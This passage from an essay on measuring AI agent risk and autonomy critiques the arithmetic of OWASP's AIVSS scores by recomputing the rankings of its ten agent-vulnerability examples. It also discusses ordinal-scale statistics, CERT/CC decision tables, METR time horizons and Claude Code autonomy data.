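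This is good advice, and few scoring systems give it, but calculating the score already breaks the rule. The factor sum divided by ten is the mean of ten ratings, each on a three-level scale whose definitions establish only an order. Like any total across dimensions, the sum also relies on an unstated assumption about their relative weight, in this case that a step on opacity counts exactly as much as a step on tools.

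The subtraction in the first formula has the same problem. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a web tool for ranking risks to AI systems, calls CVSS scores "ordinal values (ranked labels), not real numbers". If that is right, 10 minus the base score has no fixed meaning either. OWASP's identity impersonation example, in which an attacker uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive, has a base score of 7.4 and a final score of 9.3, just below cascading failures. Renumbering 7.4 as 7.7 keeps all ten base scores in the same order but moves identity impersonation above cascading failures in the final scores.

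### Changing the value of "partial"

The ratings are easier to test, because only one number is open to dispute. Let "none" stay at 0 and "full" at 1, and let "partial" be h. Any h between 0 and 1 keeps the three levels in order. OWASP's ten examples all use a threat multiplier of 0.97 and a mitigation factor of 1, so for an agent with F full ratings and P partial ratings,

score = base + (10 − base) × 0.097 × (F + hP).

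The next table applies this to all ten. The column for h = 0.5 reproduces the published scores.

| Case | Base | Full | Partial | h = 0.25 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9 | 1 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8 | 2 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Supply chain risk | 9.3 | 6 | 1 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 7 | 2 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
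| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 6 | 4 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7 | 1 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 6 | 3 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 6 | 3 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 5 | 3 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6 | 1 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.3 |

Cascading failures has four partial ratings and identity impersonation has one, so the cascading failures score depends much more on h. At h = 0.25, identity impersonation scores higher, 9.2 to 9.1.

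The factor sums, which rate how much an agent amplifies a flaw, are just as sensitive to h. Cascading failures and access control violation both have a published sum of 8.0, but their sums are equal only when h is exactly 0.5. The sum is 6 + 4h for cascading failures and 7 + 2h for access control violation, so the access control agent is rated higher if h is below 0.5, and the cascading agent is rated higher if h is above it.

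Most of the ranking doesn't depend on h, however. The ten cases form 45 pairs. Before rounding, 39 of them keep the same order for every h between 0 and 1, and the other six reverse at some value in that range. Orchestration exploitation always ranks first, tool misuse second, untraceability ninth and goal manipulation last.

| Higher at small h | Higher at large h | Order reverses at |
|---|---|---|
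| Identity impersonation | Cascading failures | h = 0.43 |
| Supply chain risk | Access control violation | h = 0.68 |
| Identity impersonation | Critical systems interaction | h = 0.71 |
| Supply chain risk | Cascading failures | h = 0.87 |
| Access control violation | Cascading failures | h = 0.91 |
| Identity impersonation | Memory manipulation | h = 0.95 |

OWASP's published ranking of the ten cases therefore stays the same if h, the score for "partial", is anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.67. Three of the reversals occur only if h is above 0.85, which would make a partial characteristic almost as bad as a full one.

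Using a single h understates how many pairs can reverse, because a partial rating need not be worth the same on every factor. If each factor has its own value between 0 and 1, four more pairs can reverse, all of them among cascading failures, critical systems interaction, memory manipulation and untraceability. The other 35 of the 45 pairs stay in a fixed order, mainly because the base scores are so far apart. For example, goal manipulation has a base score of 2.1, and no choice of values can raise its score above that of a flaw with a base score of 5.3 in an agent with five full ratings.

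The first reversal in the table is small but important. OWASP says that amplification can "significantly reshuffle" the ranking given by the base scores, and tells practitioners to set priorities by the final ranking. Yet in its ten examples, only cascading failures and identity impersonation change places. When h is below 0.43, they stay in their original order, and the final ranking is the CVSS ranking with one tie broken.

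A reader can run this check only if the assessor publishes the individual ratings. The security company Spektion works through an example with a base score of 6.0, a factor sum of 7.0, a threat multiplier of 0.97 and partial mitigation, which gives a score of 7.2 (High). If the factor sum comes from seven full ratings, changing h does not affect the score. If it comes from four full ratings and six partial ones, setting h to 0.25 reduces the score to 6.8 (Medium).

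### Differences between severity bands

Most of these reversals do not matter to users who follow OWASP's guidance and treat scores within a band as equivalent. Seven of the ten cases are Critical and three are High. Five of the six reversals, including the one between cascading failures and identity impersonation, are between Critical cases. The sixth, between identity impersonation and memory manipulation, crosses the boundary between bands, but it occurs only when h is above 0.95.

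The bands themselves are less stable. Four of the ten cases change band for some value of h.

- Memory manipulation, in which an insider poisons the database that a public relations agent relies on, moves up from High to Critical at about h = 0.58. At h = 0.6 it scores 9.0.
- Goal manipulation drops from High to Medium below about h = 0.33.
- Critical systems interaction, in which false data leads an agent to shut down a city's water supply, drops from Critical to High below about h = 0.27.
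- Cascading failures does the same below about h = 0.14.

Under OWASP's guidance, the published score of 8.9 for memory manipulation is meaningfully lower than the 9.2 for critical systems interaction. Raising the value of "partial" only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.58, makes the two scores equivalent, although neither agent has changed.

The changes so far affect whether two findings differ at all. Changing h can also reverse which finding is in the higher band, which contradicts the claim that a difference across bands stays meaningful. Two invented findings, with the scores OWASP uses to illustrate that claim, show this. Finding X has a base score of 3.8 in a cautiously built agent that rates partial on all ten factors. Finding Y has a base score of 5.4 in an agent with four full ratings and no partial ones. With OWASP's numbers, X scores 6.8, Medium, and Y scores 7.2, High. At h = 0.6, X scores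 7.4 and Y still scores 7.2. Above about h = 0.86, X is Critical while Y remains High.

An agent with ten partial ratings is unusual, and OWASP's own cases have at most four. In practice, a gap of a whole band or more is therefore decent evidence that one finding ranks above another, but a gap of a few tenths is not, even if the scores fall in different bands. The scores of 6.8 and 7.2 should have been presented as an example of an unsafe comparison, not a safe one.

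Moving the boundaries wouldn't help, because changing h raises some scores more than others, as can happen with any points total when its levels are given different numbers. OWASP also took the boundaries from CVSS for consistency, but cautions that its own scores are not directly comparable with CVSS scores.

The mitigation factor affects the bands more abruptly. Strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, so a finding with strong mitigation can score at most 6.7 and is always Medium or Low. With a factor of 0.70, the orchestration example would score 7.0 and be High. OWASP says 0.67 is provisional and may change as organisations report how well their defences work.

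### Half the amplification

OWASP could reply that it chose 0.5 deliberately, judging that a partial characteristic produces half the amplification of a full one. The ratings would then be more than ordinal, and replacing 0.5 with 0.25 would change that judgement rather than just a label. A committee of security experts is entitled to make such judgements, and a rough one may be better than none.

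The document gives no reason for the value of 0.5, although it does justify other numbers. It defends the threat multiplier of 0.97 on the grounds that attackers can turn a demonstration into a real attack with little effort, and it explains why strong mitigation should reduce a score by no more than a third. The definitions of the levels give grounds to doubt 0.5. An agent that acts freely in a sandbox can do much less damage than one that acts freely in production, so "partial" autonomy may deserve much less than half. The value for persistence could well be higher, since an attacker who controls an agent for a single session may not need it to remember anything afterwards.

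The reply also conflicts with section 3.2. "Half the amplification" means half as many points of uplift, but according to section 3.2 a point has no fixed size. OWASP would first have to say what the points measure, for example the expected loss from an attack. It could then run the same attacks on the same agent with a human approving every action, with free action in a sandbox, and with free action in production. The value 0.5 would be right for autonomy if, compared with the first configuration, the second added half as much expected loss as the third.

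Similar trials would have to support 0.5 for the other nine factors. They would also have to show that the factors can be added, meaning that autonomy increases the loss by the same amount whatever the agent's other ratings. This seems unlikely, because full autonomy increases the loss much more for an agent that can change a production database than for one that can only read public web pages. The formula raises both scores by the same amount. OWASP plans to calibrate the mitigation factor with data from real deployments, and similar data could also test the ratings.

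According to Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS*, an earlier version of the system averaged the CVSS score and an agentic score. A mild agentic rating could therefore lower a severe flaw's score. The current formula is better because it can only raise the base score before mitigation is applied, but it still depends on the spacing of the ratings.

### Decision tables instead of points

OWASP is also working on a method that doesn't use points, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), to complement the score. An assessor answers a few questions in a decision tree, and the combination of answers determines the priority.

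CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is an unfinished draft with three inputs. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws. The first column below gives the state of exploitation. "Copilot", "specialist" and "prime mover" are three levels of agentic impact, ranging from a heavily constrained assistant to an agent with broad autonomy. The last three columns show how much damage a compromise could do to the organisation or the public.

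| Exploitation | Agentic impact | Contained | Significant | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None known | Copilot | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| None known | Specialist | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| None known | Prime mover | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Public demonstration | Copilot | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Public demonstration | Specialist | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
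| Public demonstration | Prime mover | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Active | Copilot | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Active | Specialist | Out-of-cycle | Immediate | Immediate |
| Active | Prime mover | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

The levels have names instead of values, so there are no numbers to recode. The table also preserves their order, because raising any input never lowers the priority.

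A points system could reproduce the table's decisions. For example, the three levels of exploitation could be worth 0, 4 and 12 points, those of agentic impact 0, 4 and 9, and those of damage 0, 4 and 10. If totals of at least 4, 10 and 19 then mean "scheduled", "out-of-cycle" and "immediate", all 27 combinations match the table. Many other sets of points would also work. Such points merely describe decisions that people have already made for each case, whereas OWASP's formula starts with points that nobody has justified and uses them to decide what to fix.

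Further tables determine an agent's level of agentic impact. In CERT/CC's *AIVSS Execution Power*, autonomy has three levels: gated (the agent needs approval to act), scoped (it acts alone within tight bounds) and free-running (it acts alone in live systems). An 81-row table combines autonomy with tool use, self-modification and planning. An agent has "high leverage", the top level of execution power, when at least two of these four are at their highest level. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* combines execution power with how the agent adapts to its environment and how predictable it is. An agent is a "prime mover", the top level of agentic impact, when at least two of these three are at their highest level.

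Renumbering the levels doesn't affect a count of top levels, but counting can still give odd results. An agent with administrator access that can rewrite its own code is rated as having high leverage even if it is gated and cannot act without human approval. Yet the definition of high leverage describes an agent that acts autonomously with minimal supervision. An agent with the lowest execution power is classed as a prime mover, a category meant for agents with broad autonomy, if it is highly adaptive and opaque. These look like mistakes in the draft. CERT/CC can correct them by editing the relevant rows, whereas changing a weight or rating in a formula would change every other score that uses it.

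The web tool *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization* avoids arithmetic more simply, by sorting. It lists risk factors that an assessor has confirmed first, then those with inconclusive results, then those nobody has evaluated, and sorts each group by the severity of the flaw. This uses only order, but it places a Low flaw with a confirmed risk factor ahead of a Critical flaw with an unevaluated one. An organisation that wants the Critical flaw first can sort by severity before assessment status, without any new numbers.

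## Deciding when equal spacing is a safe assumption

Most of OWASP's ranking stays the same whatever value "partial" is given, so an assumption of equal spacing can be wrong but harmless. Some statisticians go further and argue that the type of scale should not restrict calculations at all. Their arguments are partly right and help show what someone who averages autonomy levels has to check.

### Football numbers

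In 1953 the psychometrician Frederic Lord answered Stevens with a story, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, which Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) retell in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. A professor sells the numbers for football shirts at a university, and the freshmen complain that theirs are unusually low. The professor objects that averaging shirt numbers makes no sense because they are only names. A statistician averages them anyway, arguing that the arithmetic works the same wherever the numbers came from.

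The statistician relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for numbers with any distribution. If a stock of numbers has standard deviation σ, the chance that the mean of a random sample of n numbers differs from the stock's mean by t or more is at most σ²/(nt²), regardless of the type of scale.

The same calculation works for autonomy levels. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 agents has a mean level of 2.65 and a standard deviation of 1.24. A supplier says it picked 100 of them at random for an audit, but their mean level is 2.15. The probability that a random sample's mean would differ from the fleet's by 0.5 or more is at most 1.24²/(100 × 0.5²), or about 6%, so the auditor has some reason to doubt the supplier's claim.

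Defenders of Stevens have to concede this use of the mean. A random sample should resemble the fleet however the levels are numbered, so an unusual mean under any numbering is evidence of an unusual sample. Averages of codes can also reveal a data-entry error, or two raters who use the digits differently. But these conclusions are about the codes or how someone chose them. The freshmen likewise complained about the numbers on their shirts, and the low average did not show that they played worse than anyone else.

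### Tests that make no mention of scales

Gaito (1980), in *Measurement Scales and Statistics*, argues that statistical procedures in general do not require a particular type of scale. Analysis of variance, a standard way to compare the means of several groups, assumes that errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, but it does not assume an interval scale. Gaito also points out that textbooks following Stevens assign the binomial test to nominal data and the sign test to ordinal data, even though both tests use the same binomial distribution.

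The type of scale does matter when interpreting a sign test. To compare agents before and after an update, a researcher counts how many moved up and how many moved down, then checks whether the split is more lopsided than coin tosses would produce. The calculation would be the same for any two categories, but calling one of them "up" requires an order. Without an order, the result would show only that one kind of change was more common than the other.

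Gaito leaves the meaning of numbers to measurement theory and says that the numbers must be meaningful for the characteristic of interest. His claim that meaning "does not enter the picture" is about tests of a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference.

If two fleets had the same share of agents at every autonomy level, their means would be equal however the levels were numbered. So if a test finds a significant difference between the means, and its assumptions hold, that is evidence that the shares differ. It doesn't establish which fleet is more autonomous, because another numbering may reverse the difference.

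The simulation that Gaito cites has the same limit. In 1966, Baker, Hardyck and Petrinovich transformed numbers from normal, rectangular and exponential distributions in ways that an interval scale does not allow. They then drew pairs of random samples and calculated t, the difference between two means relative to its sampling error. In most cases, the distribution of t was close to the theoretical one. This is reassuring about false alarms, because the theoretical distribution applies when two groups have the same mean. It does not show that the means of two groups with different distributions stay in the same order after such a transformation.

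### Raffle tickets

Velleman and Wilkinson argue that the type of scale depends on the question and on what else the analyst knows. At a reception, guests received numbered raffle tickets as they arrived, starting with 1, and the winning ticket was 126. One guest checked whether her number matched, which treats 126 as a name. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. Another guest, who had ticket 56, realised that he had arrived too early to win, which uses only the order.

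The ticket numbers supported a count because the organisers had issued them consecutively from 1. A rule can give autonomy levels a similar numerical meaning. If company policy requires one audit a year for an agent at level 1, two at level 2 and so on, the sum of a fleet's levels is the number of audits it needs each year. A fleet with a mean level of 3 then needs more audits per agent than one with a mean of 2.67. Recoding the levels would misstate the policy, so it is not admissible. However, these results apply only to audits, because the policy may require one more audit at each level even if the steps in autonomy are very unequal.

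Velleman and Wilkinson concede that a conclusion needs a suitable scale. They recommend exploring the data freely and then checking whether the scale the conclusion requires is reasonable for those data, and they call it irresponsible to do less. Their disagreement with Stevens is therefore largely about when to check. An analyst searching for patterns can average autonomy levels without harm, as long as they check the scale before reporting a result.

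The statistician John Tukey pointed out that an instrument with small calibration errors does not produce a true interval scale, but treating its readings as mere ranks would discard much of what it measured. The measurement theorists Townsend and Ashby had insisted that a statement cannot be almost meaningful, but steps can be more or less uneven. A purely ordinal reading of the user-role ladder allows one step to be a million times as large as another, though nobody believes the steps differ that much. If only such absurd step sizes would reverse a comparison, calling it meaningless is technically correct but unhelpful.

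Even on an interval scale, a comparison of averages can depend on which quantity is measured. Velleman and Wilkinson cite the psychologist Norman Anderson's example of a process that can be measured by its duration or its speed. Suppose one agent takes 1 minute for one task and 9 for another, while a second agent takes 4 minutes for each. The first agent has the longer average time, 5 minutes against 4, but also the higher average speed, about 33 tasks an hour against 15. Both comparisons are correct, so anyone drawing a conclusion from them has to state the quantity averaged as well as the scale.

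### Numbers that a procedure defines

Hand traces much of the dispute to two theories of measurement. In representational measurement, numbers stand for relations between things, such as one rod being longer than another. Several sets of numbers may represent the same relations, so recoding is a fair test. In operational measurement, the attribute is whatever the measuring procedure yields. The procedure gives each object one number, and there is no separate reality that other numbers could represent equally well.

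On the operational view, an agent's autonomy is its rubric score, so averaging those scores needs no defence. Hand quotes Reinhard Niederée's objection that this approach suits bureaucrats looking for plausible decision rules, but that in many scientific contexts it "just begs the question". Hand replies that people other than bureaucrats also need shared conventions, and that an operational measure is useful if it predicts other things.

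A company could meet that standard by showing that fleets with a higher mean level have more incidents or need more hours of supervision. The mean would then be a useful index even if the steps were uneven. Under this defence, however, two rubrics with different numbers define two different attributes, so neither can be the correct account of autonomy, and the company can't assume that what one index predicts holds for the other. The company can report that its index rose by 0.65, but an operational definition alone does not support the claim that its agents became more autonomous in the ordinary sense of the word.

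### How often the numbers matter

The most systematic evidence comes from research on well-being, where economists routinely average answers on scales such as 0 to 10. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025, revised June 2026) reproduces 28,522 estimates from 73 papers in leading economics journals. For each estimate, it looks for the least uneven steps between adjacent answers that would reverse the estimate's sign. It measures unevenness as the standard deviation of the steps divided by the largest standard deviation possible on that scale. This index is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step takes up the whole scale.

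They also tested how unevenly people use such a scale. In April 2026 they asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, then place the eleven answers along a line so the gaps matched how they had understood them. The sliders started at random positions so the layout would not suggest equal gaps. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average index was 0.17 after correcting for low effort and for people who had meant to make the gaps equal. About 36% said they had meant to make them equal, and few people had an index above 0.5.

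About 60% of the published estimates change sign under some order-preserving recoding, but only about 25% do when the index stays within the average range of 0.15 to 0.20. Among the estimates on which papers based their conclusions, those significant at the 5% level almost never change sign within that range. Estimates for trust, attitudes to risk and political preferences change sign about as easily as those for well-being, or somewhat more easily.

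The sizes of the estimated effects were less stable than their signs. Using survey data from 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated how much extra income would offset the loss of well-being associated with unemployment. The result is about $226,000 a year if the steps are equal, but ranges from $186,000 to $312,000 if the steps can have an index of up to 0.20.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018) are more pessimistic in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*. They searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, on which people typically rate how far they agree with a statement. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the steps between ratings as equal. Liddell and Kruschke show that this can produce differences between groups where none exist, hide real ones and even reverse them, so that the group with the lower true mean gets the higher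 average rating.

Average levels can rank two fleets in the wrong order even if the boundaries between levels are evenly spaced. Suppose autonomy is an underlying quantity with a bell-shaped distribution in each fleet, and the boundaries between five levels are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Fleet C has an underlying mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. Fleet D has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Fleet C is more autonomous on average, but its mean level is 3.93 and fleet D's is 4.48. This happens because many of fleet C's agents are far above the last boundary, but they all count as level 5.

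Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered-probit models, which fit bell curves to the shares, as in the earlier example of happiness in groups A and B. Bond and Lang show that the resulting order of the groups depends on the assumption of a bell curve. Unless the groups have exactly equal spreads, another shape for the underlying quantity reverses their order. One of their transformations turns a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ into a right-skewed distribution with mean exp(cμ + c²σ²/2), where a larger c gives more skew. Because the new mean also depends on σ, a group with more spread can end up with a higher mean than a group with a higher μ. If the groups have original means of 0.2 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, the second group has the higher new mean once c exceeds 0.91.

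In their empirical appendix, Bond and Lang re-examine nine well-known findings about happiness and conclude that none can be established without an assumption about the shape of the distribution. One finding comes from the American survey data on income and happiness discussed earlier. If happiness follows a bell curve each year, average happiness is slightly lower in richer years, but happiness also varies less. Stretching the bottom of the scale gives extreme unhappiness more weight, and at c = 0.68 the negative relation disappears. With more stretching the relation becomes positive, but it is not statistically significant at the 10% level until c reaches 1.87.

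Kaiser and Vendrik reply that such reversals require people to answer happiness questions in an implausible way that earlier research contradicts. Kaiser and Lepinteur add that measuring life satisfaction in whole numbers and on a continuous scale gave nearly identical results, so differences between people who gave the same whole-number answer mattered little. These replies are good ones for life satisfaction because they rest on evidence about how people use that scale. Anyone who assumes that autonomy levels are equally spaced would need similar evidence about those levels.

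### Close comparisons and high correlations

Random codings that keep categories in order usually correlate highly with equally spaced ones, so the sociologist Sanford Labovitz argued in 1970 that the choice of numbers seldom matters much. That choice can still change the result of a close comparison.

In the alternative year two from the earlier example, 50, 15, 10, 10 and 15 percent of systems were at levels 1 to 5, giving a mean of 2.25, against 2.0 in year one. Renumbering the levels as 0, 4, 5, 6 and 7 gives year one the higher mean, 2.80 against 2.75, even though the new numbers have a correlation of 0.94 with the old ones across all 200 ratings.

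A correlation of r leaves a scatter of √(1 − r²) standard deviations around the best straight-line prediction of the new numbers from the old. For r = 0.94, that is about 0.35 standard deviations, while the two years' original means are only 0.19 apart. The recoding shifts every system at the same level by the same amount, so the scatter doesn't average out in a larger fleet as random errors would. If one year has a larger share of its systems at level 2, the shift at level 2 affects that year's mean more.

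A fixed threshold causes the same problem. As with OWASP's severity bands, a score just below the threshold can move above it even if the old and new scores are almost perfectly correlated.

### Why autonomy ladders are riskier than long questionnaires

On a scale from 0 to 10, people see evenly spaced numbers between two labelled ends, which encourages them to use the numbers evenly. On the user-role ladder, a rater matches an agent to a description such as "approver", and the description determines the number. The steps between descriptions also involve different kinds of change, as shown earlier. The modest unevenness that Kaiser and Lepinteur found among survey respondents is therefore weak evidence about the spacing of this ladder. It may be a better guide to Claude's ratings of tool calls from 1 to 10, which had no strict definitions, but someone would have to test how Claude spaces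 its ratings.

Having few levels makes equal spacing safer in one respect and riskier in another. With only two levels, comparing means is the same as comparing the share at the upper level, so no recoding that keeps the levels in order can reverse the result. Each extra level adds a cutoff, and a recoding can reverse the comparison if one group has the larger share above some cutoffs but the smaller share above others. But under equal spacing, each step on a five-level ladder covers a quarter of the range, compared with a tenth on a scale from 0 to 10, so an error about a single step matters more.

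Psychologists often add up answers to many questions in the hope that the distortions in each will cancel out. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ordinal ratings does not solve or even reduce the problem. If most questions compress the top of the scale, for instance, their total does too. Long questionnaires are therefore less safe than their users often suppose, but a ladder that gives each system a single rating lacks even the chance that distortions will cancel out.

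People who use autonomy ladders also care most about the highest level, which usually contains few systems and has no upper limit. In fleet C, the most autonomous agents raised the underlying mean a great deal but could not raise the mean level above 5. Vagueness about the most autonomous agents is a serious defect when an organisation is deciding which agents to restrain, whereas some vagueness about the happiest respondents is tolerable in a job satisfaction survey.

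### A procedure for varying the steps

Someone who still wants to compare means can test how much the result depends on equal steps.

1. State the comparison in full, and find the share of systems at or above each level in both groups.
2. Decide how many times larger the largest step could be than the smallest. Do this before calculating the result, so that the result can't influence the bound.
3. Find the smallest ratio between steps that could reverse the comparison.
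4. Report the result as robust, conditional or undetermined.

For the second step, an organisation can ask several people who know the systems which step between levels they consider largest, how many times the size of the smallest it is, and why. The organisation then uses the largest ratio that anyone can defend as the bound. This bound rests on judgement rather than measurement, but it makes the assumption explicit.

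The third step needs only a little algebra. As shown earlier, the difference between two means is a sum in which each step is multiplied by the difference between the groups' shares at or above that level. Let P be the total of the positive differences and N the total of the negative ones, ignoring their minus signs. If the smallest step is s and no step is larger than R times s, the difference between the means is at least

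Ps − NRs.

This is positive as long as R is less than P/N, so no steps within that ratio can reverse the result. At exactly P/N, the means are equal if every step with a negative difference is as large as possible and every other step is as small as possible. P/N is therefore the break-even ratio. In the alternative year two, P is 0.35 and N is 0.10, which gives the earlier figure of 3.5, and no pattern of steps with a smaller ratio can reverse the order.

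A result is robust if the break-even ratio is above the bound, or if one group dominates the other, since N is then 0. It is conditional if steps within the bound can reverse it, and the report should then list the steps the result depends on. It is undetermined if the shares are unknown, if the sample is too small to establish them, or if nobody can defend a bound. In the last case, the break-even ratio is still worth publishing so that readers can apply their own bound.

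The table applies a bound of 3 to comparisons from earlier sections.

| Claim about means | P | N | Break-even ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year two is higher than year one | 0.65 | 0 | None | Robust |
| Alternative year two is higher than year one | 0.35 | 0.10 | 3.5 | Robust |
| Fleet A (levels 2, 2, 5) is higher than fleet B (levels 2, 3, 3) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 | Conditional |
| Autonomy on Claude.ai rose from November to February | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Undetermined |

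For the two fleets, the report should state the condition found earlier, that the distance from level 3 to level 5 is larger than the distance from level 2 to level 3. The second result is robust with a bound of 3 but becomes conditional with a bound of 4, so the report should always give the bound along with the result.

In the second comparison, the least uneven steps that make the two means equal are about 1.97, 1.07, 0.48 and 0.48, with an average step of 1. These steps have a value of 0.35 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's index, roughly twice the average among the survey respondents. For comparison, a five-level ladder with one step twice as large as each of the other three has an index of 0.20.

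Claims about size need a separate check. In the example with three years, the ratio of the first rise in the mean to the second could be anywhere between 1 and 4. If the largest step is at most twice the smallest, the range narrows to between 1.64 and 2.13.

If the shares come from samples, sampling error adds uncertainty. Suppose the company had estimated the shares for year one and the alternative year two from 100 systems each, drawn from much larger fleets. The share at level 2 or above fell by 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for that change would run from a fall of about 24 points to a rise of about 4. The rise of 0.25 in the mean would not be statistically significant either, even if the steps between levels were equal. The comparison would be undetermined, although the same shares give a robust result when the company has rated every system.

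A comparison of means can be robust to unequal spacing and still mislead. In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) imagine asking 100 first-year Marines and 100 first-year college students how often they feel sad, from "never" to "always". The students have the higher mean, 3.62 against 2.75, but 30 Marines and only 20 students are always sad. The order of the means would reverse only if the top step were 9.7 times as large as each of the others, so the comparison is robust under most bounds on how unequal the steps can be. Schnuerch and colleagues still consider it misleading, because neither group dominates the other, and they recommend testing for dominance before comparing any summary. If these were two fleets of agents, the fleet with the lower mean would have 50% more agents at the highest level. A report that gives the means should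 therefore also give the share of agents at that level.

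## Obtaining numbers that can be added

Varying the assumed size of the steps between levels shows how much a comparison depends on it, but not what the size is. An organisation that needs totals, for instance to budget for oversight, has to find numbers with a fixed unit. It can measure a physical quantity, test whether two ordinal scales combine additively, estimate the steps with a statistical model, or attach an expected harm to each level.

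### Measuring a physical quantity

The simplest method is to keep the levels as they are and add up a different quantity, such as minutes of unattended work, approvals per task or money spent without a sign-off. The organisation chooses a quantity with a unit and a true zero, measures it the same way for every system, and reports the total under that quantity's own name.

The best-known quantity of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculated it from 228 software tasks. Engineers attempted each task against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's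 "human time". Where METR had too few valid timings, as it did for 29% of the tasks, it used an expert's figure instead. Each AI system then tried every task several times on its own. METR's original model relates the system's chance of success p to the human time t:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

When p is one half, the left side is 0, so the horizon is the time t at which log₂ t equals α/β. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizons of the leading systems doubled every four months on METR's original plot. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in METR's November update.

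Minutes form a ratio scale, so one horizon can meaningfully be called twice another, but that doesn't mean one system is twice as capable, let alone twice as autonomous. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about the speed of AI progress need an interval scale of capability, and that nobody has one. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. Lewis points out that if capability rose in proportion to minutes, the 426-minute gain between these versions would be a bigger advance than the 293 minutes gained from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

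On a logarithmic scale, the same upgrade is about 1.3 doublings, while going from 1 minute to 293 takes more than eight. This scale seems more reasonable, but measuring how long tasks take cannot establish whether minutes or doublings are the right unit of autonomy, and the choice can change which of two fleets ranks higher. Suppose one fleet has two agents with horizons of 1 and 100 minutes, and another has two agents with horizons of 30 minutes each. The first fleet has the higher mean in minutes, 50.5 against 30, but the second has the higher mean logarithm.

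A horizon also measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long anyone leaves the agent alone. Anthropic stresses this difference when comparing METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 with its own figure of about 42 minutes for the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code's working times. The five hours is how long a human would take to do tasks that the model attempts with no human interaction and no real consequences. The 42 minutes is how long Claude Code runs before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Running times can be added to give a fleet's total unattended hours, but horizons can't be added this way because two agents with five-hour horizons aren't equivalent to one agent with a ten-hour horizon.

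The estimates have practical weaknesses too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, partly because the suite had few very long tasks and the human times for many of those were guesses. Human times also depend on who does the tasks. According to Lewis, METR's own engineers did tasks from METR's code about ten times faster than the people it hired to provide timings. A horizon measured on one kind of task may not apply to another. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

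Running time is closer to autonomy in practice, but other factors also affect it. The median turn in Claude Code, meaning one stretch of work before the agent stops, lasts about 45 seconds. It has stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, even while the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy because more capable models may finish the same work sooner and subagents shorten turns by working in parallel, while more ambitious tasks lengthen them. The users are also changing, and Anthropic can observe only the net result.

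The model's speed alone can greatly change how long a turn lasts. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of generating output, fast mode would cut it to 18 minutes without making the agent less independent. The longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January. Anthropic suspects this is partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people returned from their holidays with more tightly defined projects.

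Counting human interventions avoids the problem of speed, but different counts can disagree. New users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They therefore grant more autonomy by the first count but appear to grant less by the second. Anthropic explains that they have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in. All of these counts are on ratio scales, so each can be added or averaged, but using one to measure autonomy still requires an argument that it is a good measure.

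### Testing whether two ladders add

The British committee that debated Stevens's loudness scale had doubts about measuring sensations because two sensations cannot be combined as two rods can be laid end to end. In 1964, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that a quantity can be established without this kind of combination. Their theory, conjoint measurement, starts from two attributes that jointly affect a third. If the order of the results follows certain rules, the two attributes can be given numbers that can be added.

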